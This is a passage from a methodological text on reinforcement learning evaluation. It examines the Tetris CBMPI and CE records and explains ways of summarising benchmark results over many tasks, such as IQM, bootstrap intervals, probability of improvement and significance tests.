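Thiery and Scherrer (2009), in *Building Controllers for Tetris*, explain why scores vary so much from game to game. The height of the pile rises and falls at random, and sometimes the board empties. Each return to a low pile effectively restarts the game, so a policy that has already cleared ten million lines is hardly closer to losing than one that has just begun. Scores therefore follow a nearly exponential distribution, with a standard deviation close to the mean.

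If DT-20 averages 51 million lines, half of its games should end before 35 million lines, one in 20 should end before 2.6 million, and one in 20 should pass 153 million.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this pattern in *Bitboard version of Tetris AI*. They played 10,000 games on the small board with the published weights of DT-10 and another 10,000 with those of DT-20. The mean was 5,152 for DT-10, with a standard deviation of 5,138, and 4,189 for DT-20, with a standard deviation of 4,153.

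Because the standard deviation equals the mean, the error of an average over N games depends only on N:

95% relative error ≈ 2/√N

| Games | 95% error | Where researchers used this number |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±45% | Each policy in the 100-run averages on the standard board |
| 30 | ±37% | Each point on the 2009 learning curves |
| 100 | ±20% | The 2009 scores of DU and BDU |
| 10,000 | ±2% | The table of best policies |

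Measuring the average score precisely takes a lot of computing time. Playing 10,000 games of 51 million lines takes about 1.3 trillion pieces. The fastest policies that Thiery and Scherrer studied in 2009 placed 50,000 to 100,000 pieces a second on a desktop computer, so this test would have taken such a machine 150 to 300 days.

The version of the paper that Gabillon and colleagues submitted had no measure of uncertainty. The conference, NIPS, published the reviews and the authors' reply, and two of the three reviewers asked for confidence intervals. One was particularly worried about the table of best policies because the variation between games was "probably huge". The reviewer was right about the variation, but 10,000 games are enough to give a reliable average despite it.

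### The record for a single policy

With an error of 2%, DT-20's score is 51 ± 1.0 million lines and BDU's is 36 ± 0.7 million. DT-20 leads by 15 million lines, with a 95% interval of about ±1.2 million. If each policy had played only 20 games, the interval would have been ±28 million, and the experiment could not have shown which policy was better.

The next step is to check for selection effects, because Gabillon and colleagues picked the best policies from all their experiments. Scores from 20 games are too noisy for that choice. If 100 policies all had a true average of 20 million, the luckiest would score about 33 million over 20 games. But they played 10,000 games with the policies they had picked, which removes nearly all of this luck. Even if they retested several policies and reported the best, the 2% error in a 10,000-game average makes a false record unlikely.

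Selection may have inflated DU's score, but the evidence is weak. Thiery and Scherrer found DU and BDU by taking a few policies from high spikes in the learning curves and playing 100 games with each (*Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross Entropy*, 2009). DU scored 35 million in that test and 31 million over 10,000 games in 2013. That drop is well within the 20% error, and BDU scored 36 million both times.

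The older policies, DU and BDU, also played under the same rules as the new ones. Gabillon and colleagues told the reviewers that they had run both in their own program instead of copying the scores. The policy record therefore stands, because DT-20 is clearly better than the other three policies under these rules.

The record is much weaker evidence that CBMPI is better than CE, because the expected best score rises with the number of runs and CBMPI had far more of them. Thiery and Scherrer could do only one training run for each set of features, so BDU is the best policy from a single run. DT-20 is the best from at least 100 runs, and probably more, since the 2013 authors also tried different values of m. The features differed as well. BDU uses 28 and DU uses eight, while DT-20 has one that neither of them includes.

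A fairer comparison would have set CBMPI's best policy against the best one that CE found in the authors' own experiments, with the same features and the same program. One reviewer asked for that CE policy, and the authors replied that it had scored 34 million lines and that they would include it in the final paper. It is not in the table of best policies in either version, and Scherrer and colleagues instead call BDU the best policy learned by CE. Including the 34 million would not have threatened the record. The reply doesn't give the number of games behind that score. If it was 20, luck alone could account for most of its lead over CE's average.

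### The averages over 100 runs

The two papers describe CBMPI's and CE's average results on the standard board as similar, and do not claim that CBMPI's average is higher. A reader who sees only 51 million against 36 million could easily miss this.

Scherrer and colleagues suggest that the best policies can differ so much despite similar averages because "the learning process in CBMPI has more variance in its performance". This is plausible and matches the earlier example of an erratic algorithm and a steady one with equal means.

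Thiery and Scherrer had already seen the same thing with CE itself. They trained CE ten times with each of two rules for widening the bell curves, using the older features. All ten runs with a constant amount of widening ended between 100,000 and 200,000 lines, while those with an amount that shrank over time ended anywhere from 5,000 to 250,000. The shrinking amount produced the best single run, although its average was lower. They chose the constant amount for DU and BDU because they could do only one run of each and wanted a reliable result.

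Neither Tetris paper gives the standard deviation between CBMPI's runs, but it is possible to make a rough estimate. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. If DT-20 were the best of 100 runs with bell-shaped scores and a mean of 21 million, the spread would be

s = (51 − 21)/2.51 ≈ 12 million lines

The standard error of the 100-run mean would then be about 1.2 million. A 98% interval would be ±2.8 million, or about ±3.1 million after adding the noise from testing each policy over only 20 games.

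In their reply to the reviewers, the authors promised 98% intervals with a "maximal range" of 3 million lines around a mean of about 22 million. This could mean ±3 million, which matches the estimate, or a total width of 3 million, which would imply a spread of only about 6 million. The reply favours ±3 million, because it also gives the ranges for the table of best policies as three times smaller, or about 1 million. Over 10,000 games, the 98% interval is ±0.8 million for BDU and ±1.2 million for DT-20, so 1 million makes sense only as the distance on each side of the mean.

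The agreement is not strong evidence for the formula. *High-Dimensional Function Approximation for Knowledge-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Jaśkowski, Szubert and colleagues, 2015) reports both best scores and confidence intervals for SZ-Tetris, a harder variant that uses only the S and Z pieces. For four of the five learning methods in the paper, the spread estimated from the best score is roughly twice the spread implied by the confidence intervals.

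The same calculation for CE, with a best score of 34 million and a mean of 20 million, gives a spread of 5.6 million. This fits the explanation that CBMPI is more variable. With these spreads, CBMPI's lead of 1 million lines in the 2013 averages has a 95% interval from about −2 million to 4 million, so the experiment does not show that either algorithm has a higher average on the standard board.

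On the small board, by contrast, CBMPI averaged 4,300 lines in the 2013 paper and 4,200 in the journal version, compared with 3,000 for CE. If the interval given in the reply, at most 300 lines, is the distance on each side of the average, the gap is more than six standard errors. Chance is then not a serious explanation, although one algorithm may have had more help than the other.

Jaśkowski and colleagues show how to present results like these without confusing anyone. Their table has separate columns for an algorithm's average, its number of runs and its best policy. These are three of the rows, with 95% intervals:

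| Algorithm on SZ-Tetris | Average | Runs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, 21 hand-made features | 124.8 ± 13.1 | 10 | 180.6 ± 1.2 |
| VD-CMA-ES, lookup tables for small areas of the board | 219.7 ± 2.8 | 10 | 232.0 ± 1.4 |
| TD(0), lookup tables for larger areas | 218.0 ± 5.2 | 50 | 294.8 ± 1.4 |

VD-CMA-ES and TD(0) have nearly the same average, but their best policies differ by 63 lines, much as in the comparison of CE with CBMPI. The table shows that TD(0) had five times as many runs, and so more chances to produce a high-scoring policy. It also shows that TD(0) needed only 4 million training games, compared with 100 million for VD-CMA-ES.

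### Whether CBMPI needs fewer samples

An algorithm that matches the old average with less training is still an advance. In these papers, a sample is one simulated move. After eight iterations on the standard board, CBMPI had used 256 million samples and CE had used 1,700 million, more than six times as many.

The sample counts for CBMPI are not fully consistent. The 2013 paper gives a budget of 16 million samples per iteration, which makes 128 million after eight iterations, not 256 million. The text of the journal version gives 32 million per iteration, which makes 256 million, but a figure caption still gives 16 million.

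According to the reply to the reviewers, CBMPI did slightly worse than CE in the submitted paper, using almost 13 times fewer samples. The authors then gave CBMPI more samples, and it matched CE with six times fewer. Dividing CE's 1,700 million samples by 128 million gives 13.3, and dividing by 256 million gives 6.6. Most likely, the authors doubled CBMPI's budget from 16 to 32 million samples per iteration and forgot to change the figure everywhere. CBMPI used far fewer samples than CE with either budget, but someone who repeats the experiment with 16 million per iteration may get a lower score.

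These new runs also addressed a reviewer's objection. CE had the higher final score in the submitted version, so the reviewer argued that CBMPI learned faster at first but had not matched CE's performance. The reviewer also suggested plotting scores against samples so that readers could compare the algorithms at any sample budget. The published curves still plot scores against iterations, although one CE iteration can use many more samples than one CBMPI iteration.

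A more serious objection is that CBMPI started from boards taken from games played by DU, which was already one of the best Tetris policies in the world. CE had no such help, and the 256 million samples don't include those used to train DU. Gabillon and colleagues replied that CBMPI doesn't use DU's weights, and that CE couldn't use DU without them. But Thiery and Scherrer had published those weights, and the reviewer had suggested using DU to choose CE's first bell curves. None of these papers reports results for CE started that way, so the effect of the head start is unknown.

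CBMPI did poorly with boards from DU, which keeps its pile low, until the researchers selected boards with a wider range of heights. Algorta and Şimşek (2019), in *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*, list the need for such prepared boards among the open problems in Tetris research. They also write that CBMPI takes at least as long as the 2009 approach to reach a good level, so using fewer samples does not necessarily save time.

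The authors had a better answer to the same reviewer's complaint that five extra features gave CBMPI an unfair advantage. They explained that only CBMPI's estimate of future lines used the extra features, while its policy used the same nine features as CE's. They also gave the five features to λ-policy iteration, an older algorithm in the comparison. Its score on the small board rose from 400 to 800, still far below CBMPI's.

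The advantage in samples is also specific to the standard board with the newer features. On the small board, ten iterations took 80 million samples for CBMPI and 65 million for CE. This makes sense, because CBMPI saves samples by not playing whole games, and games on the small board are short. With the older 22 features, both algorithms needed 150 million samples to reach their best scores. The claim that CBMPI needs fewer samples is sound for the standard board if a good policy is already available to supply the boards. The papers don't show whether it holds without such a policy.

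### Small changes to the rules

Until 2009, the best policy for choosing moves without knowing the next piece was one that Pierre Dellacherie, a self-described average player, had tuned by hand. Thiery and Scherrer used it to measure how much the details of a Tetris program matter.

| Rules | Dellacherie's average score |
|---|---|
| Simplified game, with moves that end the game excluded if possible | 5.2 million ± 20% |
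| The same, but with 19 rows instead of 20 | 2.5 million ± 20% |
| 20 rows, with moves that end the game allowed | 850,000 ± 20% |
| Original game, where each piece needs room to appear on the board | 660,000 ± 27% |

The policy's weights were the same in every case. The number of rows on the board matters when comparing scores. One influential study in the 1990s ended the game as soon as a square in the top row was full, so it effectively used 19 rows. Excluding fatal moves raises the score sixfold, but Thiery and Scherrer had never seen a paper mention whether it excluded them.

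Jaśkowski and colleagues found a similar effect in SZ-Tetris. They could not clear more than 50 lines with the hand-made features without a rule that avoids fatal moves. With the rule, two algorithms averaged 117 and 125 lines.

By comparison, DT-20's lead over BDU is 42%. If Gabillon and colleagues had copied BDU's score from a paper that used different rules, the comparison could not have shown which policy was better. Anyone who gets 60 million lines from a new policy in their own Tetris program has the same problem if they compare that score with DT-20's published one. DT-20's nine weights are public, so they can run DT-20 in the same program and compare the two scores.

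Chen and colleagues did this to check their own program, but with only ten games per policy on the standard board. DT-20 averaged 75 million lines and DT-10 averaged 54 million. The 75 million comes from the same policy, so it is not a new record. If scores are exponentially distributed, ten games averaging 75 million give a 95% interval for the true mean of about 44 to 157 million, which includes 51 million.

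DT-10's result is harder to explain, since its published score is 29 million. If that were its true average in the new program, ten games would average 54 million or more only about 1% of the time. The new program may be slightly easier, or the ten games may have been lucky. On the small board, where Chen and colleagues played 10,000 games, their scores were within about 3% of the published ones. A few hundred more games on the standard board would probably settle the question.

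### How the record looks in a survey

Algorta and Şimşek's survey has a table of Tetris results from 1996 to 2013. A note under it explains that it includes only the highest score from each publication. These are some of the entries:

| Entry in the survey | Lines | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Dellacherie's policy | 660,000 | Average over 56 games of the original, harder version |
| Böhm and others, evolutionary algorithm | 480 million | A policy that also sees the next piece |
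| Thiery and Scherrer, CE | 35 million | Best policy from one training run, over 100 games |
| Gabillon and others, CBMPI | 51 million | Best policy from at least 100 runs, over 10,000 games |

According to the survey's text, small changes to the game cause large differences in scores, and the table marks the policy that sees two pieces. But a reader who looks only at the table will conclude that CBMPI beats CE by 46% and that CE improved on Dellacherie's policy by a factor of 53. The table lists only the highest scores, so it omits the averages over 100 runs, which were equal or nearly equal for CBMPI and CE. Under the same rules, CE improved on Dellacherie's policy by a factor of about seven.

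### Where the record stands

Later researchers have mostly moved to smaller versions of Tetris, because good policies take too long to play on the standard board. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on the small board in five separate runs. They reported an average of 4,900 lines, compared with 4,200 for CBMPI, and a best run of 5,300, compared with 5,000 for DT-10. They considered the standard board infeasible for their method. They also accurately described the 51 million lines as the best result "for a single run".

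Their lead on the small board is probably more than luck. A best score of 5,300 and a mean of 4,900 suggest a spread of about 340 lines between runs, and their average is 700 lines higher than CBMPI's. But the size of the lead is uncertain because they copied CBMPI's scores instead of running it in their own program, and their averages come from the last 10,000 games of training.

Chen and colleagues trained PPO on the small board and reached about 3,800 lines, but they were more interested in speed. Their table lists 65 million training samples for CE and 8 million for CBMPI, and they conclude that CE needed about ten times as many. But the 8 million is CBMPI's budget for one iteration. Over ten iterations it used 80 million, more than CE. The table also lists 200,000 samples for Elfwing and colleagues' network, which trained for 400,000 whole games on this board. Claims about sample efficiency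 therefore need to be checked as carefully as scores, starting with the units.

The same table includes a method called STEW, which averaged 4,800 lines. STEW played with a "7-bag" generator, which Chen and colleagues describe as a simplified setting. The generator deals the seven shapes in shuffled sets, so long runs of awkward pieces can't occur, and STEW's score shouldn't be ranked with the others.

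SZ-Tetris is also still in use. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), AI agents given different sets of values wrote programs to play it. The best group averaged 223.0 lines, and the comparison table labels the published 294.8 and 232.0 as scores of the best agents. The group's average should be compared with the averages of those two methods, 218.0 and 219.7, so the agents' programs did about as well as typical trained networks. However, the agents worked under a limit of one second of computing time per game, while the older methods had no stated limit.

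In March 2026, Chen and colleagues still used 51 million lines as their reference for the standard board, and none of these later papers reports a better policy on it. DT-20 therefore appears to hold the published record for policies that see only the current piece. Few researchers now test on the standard board, so the record's age is weak evidence that it would be hard to beat.

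## Summarising results over many tasks

The Tetris comparison involved one game, but most claims in reinforcement learning cover a suite of tasks, such as the 26 games of Atari 100k. New algorithms rarely win on every game. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) presents a method that beat BBF, a strong earlier algorithm for this benchmark, on 15 of the 26 games. If each game were a coin toss, 15 or more wins would occur 28% of the time, so a count like this is weak evidence that one algorithm is better. The count also ignores the size of each win.

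Researchers therefore combine the scores into one number. They put the scores on a common scale and then average them, and the choice of scale or type of average can change which algorithm comes first.

### Putting scores on one scale

A Breakout score of 100 and a Pong score of 15 can't be averaged sensibly, because the games award points differently. The usual solution for Atari is the human-normalised score:

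normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On the normalised scale, random play gets 0 and an average human player gets 1. If random play averages 100 points on a game and people average 500, an agent with 300 points gets 0.5. The agent's gain over random play is divided by the human gain, so on a game where people do little better than random play, a decent agent can get a normalised score of 5 or more.

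Other benchmarks use other reference points. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, researchers divide by the maximum score of 1,000. Many papers on Procgen, a suite of 16 games with randomly generated levels, divided by PPO's score. Agarwal and colleagues found that this gave a few games far too much influence, and recommended using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. In the offline experiments of Omi and colleagues, a score of 1 is the average return of the person or trained agent that produced the dataset.

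The choice of reference scores can determine which method has the higher average normalised score. Suppose random play scores 0 on two games, one method scores 200 and 50, and another scores 100 on both. If the human scores are 100 and 100, the first method's normalised average is 1.25 and the second's is 1. If the human scores are 200 and 50, the two averages are reversed. For this reason, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, combine comparisons with several reference algorithms instead of relying on one.

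### What the mean and the median miss

*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gives the average human-normalised scores of four well-known agents on each Atari 100k game. The mean over the 26 games is about 1.1, where 1 is the human score, but the agents beat the human score on only ten games. Their averages on Boxing (6.35) and Krull (5.33) contribute about 41% of the total, and without these two games the mean falls to 0.70.

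The median is 0.67. With 26 games, it is the average of the 13th and 14th scores when the games are ranked by score. Boxing and Krull don't affect it, but the agents could also score zero on the 12 lowest games without changing it.

The median is also biased when it is computed from only a few runs. Suppose an agent always scores 0.2 on one game and 0.3 on another, and on a third game half of its runs score 0 and half score 1.2. The true averages are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so the true median is 0.3. With one run per game, the median is 0.2 half the time and 0.3 the other half, or 0.25 on average. Averaging over more experiments of the same size would not remove this error, but more runs per game would reduce it.

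### The Atari 100k study

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR), and a version of DrQ with standard settings for random actions, 100 times on each of the 26 games. Including 100 extra runs per game for DER, the study took 18,200 runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

They then used these runs to imitate smaller studies. They randomly drew from 3 to 100 runs per game, calculated the median over games, and repeated this 100,000 times. The spread of the results shows what different research teams could have reported if each had trained the same algorithm a few times.

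The medians varied so much that some published rankings were unreliable. The papers on CURL, SPR and DrQ had reported medians higher than the average of the simulated studies, and the published figure for DER was too low. OTR had appeared to be better than DER, but the new runs suggest that DER may be better. (Part of CURL's advantage came from its scoring protocol, as described earlier.)

The bias was large enough to affect comparisons. SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over the standard version of DrQ. The size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so it doesn't cancel out when one algorithm's median is subtracted from another's.

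Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs per game, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers considered enough. They tested this by comparing SPR with a copy whose scores they raised by a fixed percentage. With the median, detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. When they left the copy's scores unchanged, the two could still differ by 20% with 100 runs.

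Most research teams could not afford that many runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended summaries that get more information from the same runs. They also released rliable, a Python library that calculates these summaries.

### Calculating the alternatives

This invented table has two methods, three games and four runs per game. The scores are human-normalised.

| Game | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
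| Easy | 0.9, 4.0, 5.0, 6.1 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 |
| Medium | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |
| Hard | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |

Method A has a higher mean than Method B (1.60 versus 0.90), but B is better on two of the three games. A's lead comes entirely from three runs on the easy game.

The **interquartile mean (IQM)** is the average of the middle half of a method's scores, here the middle six of 12. For A, these are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which average 0.63. For B, they are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, which average 0.85. Agarwal and colleagues found that in small studies the IQM varied much less than the median and had much less bias. For SPR, going from 3 runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.05 and the expected IQM by only 0.006.

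**Stratified bootstrap interval.** The ordinary bootstrap, described earlier, resamples the scores from one task. The stratified version resamples every task separately, so each one keeps its share of the total:

1. Draw four scores at random from B's four scores on the easy game, allowing repeats. Do the same for the medium game and the hard game. One draw might be 1.2, 1.4, 1.4, 1.9; then 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0; then 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5.
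2. Calculate the IQM of these 12 scores, which is 0.87 for this draw.
3. Repeat many times. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions.
4. Put the results in order and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

This table is small enough to work out the probability of every outcome exactly. The interval is 0.77 to 0.93 for B and 0.55 to 1.32 for A. A's interval is so wide because of its one poor run on the easy game, which scored 0.9. About 32% of the resamples leave out that run, which brings a score of 4.0 or more into the middle half and raises the IQM to 1 or higher. With only three games, dropping a quarter of the scores from each end may not remove all the extreme ones.

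B leads by 0.22 on the IQM, and the same procedure gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.3 for the difference, so these runs don't establish which method has the higher IQM.

**Performance profile.** For each threshold, count the share of runs that score above it:

| Threshold | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 67% |
| 1 | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% |

Plotting these shares against the threshold gives a falling curve for each method. If one method's curve is never below the other's, that method is at least as good by any summary based on the pooled scores. Here the curves cross at a threshold a little above 1, which is why the mean and the IQM disagree. When no score is negative, the area under a method's curve equals its mean score.

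The **probability of improvement** is the chance that a random run of B beats a random run of A on a randomly chosen game. To calculate it, we compare every run of B with every run of A on each game, find the share of pairs that B wins, counting ties as half, and average the shares across games. B wins 4 of the 16 pairs on the easy game and 14 of 16 on each of the others, so the probability is the average of 25%, 87.5% and 87.5%, or 67%. It doesn't depend on the size of the wins.

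**Optimality gap.** This is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target, usually 1:

optimality gap = average of max(1 − score, 0)

The gap is 0.41 for A and 0.27 for B, and lower is better. A run that scores 6.1 counts the same as one that scores 1, so the gap suits people who want human-level play on every game and don't care about scores above that level.

### Re-examining other benchmarks

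Agarwal and colleagues used these tools to check claims on three more benchmarks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, they compared nine algorithms on six tasks. The papers on eight of the algorithms had claimed an improvement over at least one of the others, usually because of higher mean scores. Most of these algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to beat, and many of the intervals overlapped heavily. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many of the improvements were "spurious", but "unproven" would be safer, since overlapping intervals don't show that two algorithms are equal.

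On the full Atari benchmark, with 200 million frames of training per game, the intervals for C51 overlapped substantially with those for DQN trained with a newer optimiser, although C51 had a reputation for being much better than DQN. The intervals for M-IQN and Rainbow also overlapped, although the M-IQN paper had claimed a higher median than Rainbow's.

Several algorithms had been reported to beat others on Procgen. When these pairs were compared using ten runs per game, UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, and several other claimed improvements had probabilities of 50–70%. Agarwal and Castro (2021), in *RLiable*, the blog post that introduced the library, suggest that some of these other improvements could be spurious too.

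That is fair for UCB-DrAC, but a figure of 60% is easy to misread. It is the chance that a run of the new algorithm beats a run of the earlier one, not the chance that the new algorithm is better on average. If scores follow a bell curve and the new algorithm is better by half a standard deviation on every game, the probability of improvement is only 64%. If it is better by a full standard deviation, the probability is 76%.

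If two algorithms were identical, an experiment with 16 games and ten runs per game would give a value of 50%, with a 95% range of about 6.5 percentage points either way. A value of 60% would therefore be good evidence of a small improvement on those games, but 53% would not.

### Intervals from few runs

The stratified bootstrap works better than the bootstrap on a single task because it pools scores from all the tasks. Three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores. But each game's scores are still resampled from only three values, which makes the interval too narrow.

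For the mean over many tasks, resampling n scores gives a variance that is, on average, (n − 1)/n times the true variance. With three runs, the interval is about 18% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 89% of the time. This rises to about 92% with five runs and 94% with ten.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the intervals by drawing small sets from 200 runs of DER. They also found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs per game, but good with ten. For the average on a single game, even 30 runs were often not enough. Increasing the number of resamples doesn't help. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses 50,000 resamples with three runs per game, which makes the calculation precise but adds no information about the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a higher nominal level instead.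 By the calculation above, a nominal level of 98.4% with three runs per game would give roughly 95% coverage.

Jordan and colleagues were much more pessimistic, concluding that researchers shouldn't trust bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per environment, although one of their captions gives 50 for the version that weights all environments equally. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on 14 simple environments, treated the results as the truth, and drew 1,000 simulated studies of each size from them.

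Agarwal and colleagues checked one interval at a time, while Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, so they used a confidence level of about 99.96% for each interval. Such an interval depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where ten runs give almost no information. Ten runs may therefore be enough for one summary of one algorithm but far too few to rank eight.

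### What trimming hides

The IQM is robust because it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, but those scores sometimes matter. If three of Method B's four runs on the hard game had scored 0 instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, its IQM would still be 0.85. The IQM can also leave out rare successes. If Method A's three best runs had scored ten times as much, its IQM would still be 0.63.

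In *SUN* (2026), a paper on algorithms that explore new situations, one version of the method ranks second by IQM but fifth by median coverage, a measure of how much of the environment the agent explored. Some of that version's runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes, and the IQM leaves them out. Someone choosing an algorithm for a robot would want to know about these failures.

On Atari, trimming mostly removes games, although researchers often describe it as a way to remove unusual runs. Lim and colleagues checked which runs fell outside the middle half for six agents with five runs per game. Almost all the runs on Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull were in the top quarter, and almost all those on Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway were in the bottom quarter. An algorithm might therefore make real progress on Seaquest without improving its trimmed score.

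They also found that DIAMOND, an agent that learns a visual simulation of each game, had a serious weakness that the usual summaries did not show. It had the highest mean at the time, 1.46, and led on nearly every other standard summary. But on the 13 games that were hardest for earlier agents, it did worse than every other agent compared. Its average on the 13 easier games was 21 times its average on the harder ones. Given the overall mean, these averages work out to about 2.8 and 0.13.

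Lim and colleagues propose combining the two halves with a harmonic mean, which is low if either half is low:

combined score = 2 × easier × harder / (easier + harder)

For DIAMOND this gives about 0.25. The formula rewards progress on hard games, but it depends on how the games are divided. The division is based on the results of four earlier agents, with a cut-off at 0.75, and other agents or another cut-off would have put some games in a different group. The same paper introduced both the measure and the agent that scores best on it, JEDI. JEDI's ordinary mean is 1.36, lower than DIAMOND's.

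A simpler remedy is to report the mean of the lowest quarter of runs beside the IQM, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest for people interested in the hardest tasks. In the invented table, this mean is 0.1 for Method A and 0.3 for Method B. B's figure would drop to 0 if three of its runs on the hard game failed. Jordan and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean because it includes the worst runs, but on Atari a few huge scores can easily outweigh those runs.

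A performance profile includes every run, but it doesn't show which games the poor runs come from. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that a separate profile for each task would solve this, but their study of two algorithms would have needed more than 100 plots.

### When the ranking depends on the summary

In the invented table, Method A has the better mean, but Method B does better on every other summary. Agarwal and colleagues found similar disagreements on the full Atari benchmark, where the ranking of the algorithms depended on the summary used. DreamerV2 and M-IQN both scored above 50 on the game James Bond. Averaged over 55 games, that one score added more than 0.9 to each algorithm's mean, which is nearly the full difference between random and human play.

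Some disagreements have no solution. Suppose three algorithms always get the same score each time they are trained, and rank as follows on three games:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Game 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Game 3 | Z | X | Y |

The probability of improvement is useful for comparing two algorithms but can't always rank three. For example, algorithm X can have a 67% probability of improvement over Y, Y 67% over Z, and Z 67% over X. More runs wouldn't resolve this cycle, because there is no noise in this example.

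Combining rankings of algorithms from many games is a familiar problem in voting theory, with games as voters and algorithms as candidates. By Arrow's theorem, no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews work that applies this theory to benchmarks, including a 2024 argument by Zhang and Hardt that benchmarks with more diverse tasks give less stable rankings. *Beyond Arrow* also looks for cases where all the conditions can be met because the rankings follow a common pattern. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use the size of each win, but the sizes depend on how the scores are normalised.

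Researchers should therefore choose a main summary that matches their claim before they see the results. The IQM suits a claim about typical performance, and the optimality gap or the lowest quarter suits a claim about reliability. If another standard summary reverses the ranking, researchers should tell readers.

### Claims about other games

The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but keeps the same tasks, so its confidence interval reflects how much the results might vary if someone trained the algorithms again on those tasks. It doesn't account for how the results might differ on other tasks.

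Omi and colleagues' collection of 57 continuous-control datasets gives an idea of how much the choice of tasks matters. They drew thousands of random subsets and checked how often the winner differed from the winner on the full set, by both IQM and optimality gap:

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

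Many published evaluations use 10 to 15 datasets. Omi and colleagues also searched the random subsets and found that each of three algorithms came first by a clear margin on at least one of them. A researcher who picks the tasks after seeing the results could do the same. The percentages may understate the problem, because every subset came from the collection used to define the right answer.

A researcher can estimate performance on similar but unseen tasks by resampling the tasks as well as the runs. When Agarwal and colleagues did this for the full Atari benchmark, the confidence intervals became much wider. This method treats the games as a random sample from a larger population, so the result doesn't apply to very different tasks.

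*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), a study of language models that learn from examples in their prompts, compares conditions on 40 tasks with three seeds each. It averages the results over seeds for each task, then analyses the 40 differences between conditions. The paper argues that averaging over tasks first would hide the variation between tasks and give misleadingly narrow intervals. This is right for a claim about tasks in general, but an interval based on runs is appropriate for a claim about those 40 tasks only, because the variation between them is then not a source of error.

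Near-duplicates of a task also need care because they add less information than new tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified versions of Atari games. It averages the results for each game's modified versions before calculating the IQM, so that a game with many versions doesn't count more than the others.

### The dispute over significance tests

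Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests and recommend reporting the size of the improvement with an interval. They object that a test reduces the evidence to "significant" or "not significant", although p = 0.04 and p = 0.06 differ little. They also argue that people misread the results. A non-significant result doesn't show that two algorithms are equal. In their data, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it. And with enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant.

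Supporters of tests accept much of this. Colas and colleagues, who recommend testing in their 2018 paper, make the same point there about non-significant results. They argue that researchers do make yes-or-no claims, such as "our method is better", and that a test limits how often such claims are false.

Intervals don't avoid the problem, because most readers use them as tests by checking whether the interval for a difference excludes zero. Agarwal and colleagues call a probability of improvement statistically significant if it is above 50% and its interval excludes 50%. Intervals that are too narrow therefore lead to too many false claims. With three runs per game and coverage of 89%, the false-positive rate would be about 11%.

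Statistical tests have well-developed methods for handling many comparisons, and researchers can apply some of these to confidence intervals too. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends widening bootstrap intervals with a Bonferroni correction when a study compares many algorithms on many benchmarks.

Tests can also help a researcher decide when to stop adding runs. Testing repeatedly as runs come in normally raises the false-positive rate, as described earlier, but *AdaStop* (Mathieu, 2023) presents a test designed for this. The researcher adds runs in batches and tests after each one, with thresholds that keep the chance of any false claim low across all the comparisons. The researcher can therefore stop early on easy comparisons, which leaves more computing time for close ones.

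Bootstrap intervals and significance tests work well together. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) trains each method 50 or 100 times per task and reports the IQM with a bootstrap interval, along with corrected p-values from the Mann–Whitney test, which uses the same counts of winning pairs as the probability of improvement. The interval shows how large the gain might be, and the p-value shows how surprising the result would be if the two methods had the same distribution of scores.

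A significance test can mislead if it counts the wrong unit. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) compares agents on 12 Atari games with ten seeds each. It matches the runs by game and seed to make 120 pairs, then uses a sign test to check whether one agent wins more pairs than chance would explain. If one agent always won on eight of the games and always lost on the other four, it would win 80 of the 120 pairs, and the test would give p = 0.0002. Counting each game once would give eight wins out of 12 and p = 0.19. The first result is strong evidence that the agent wins more often on these 12 games, but the second is weak evidence that it would win on most other games.

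## Reporting when a training run is too expensive to repeat

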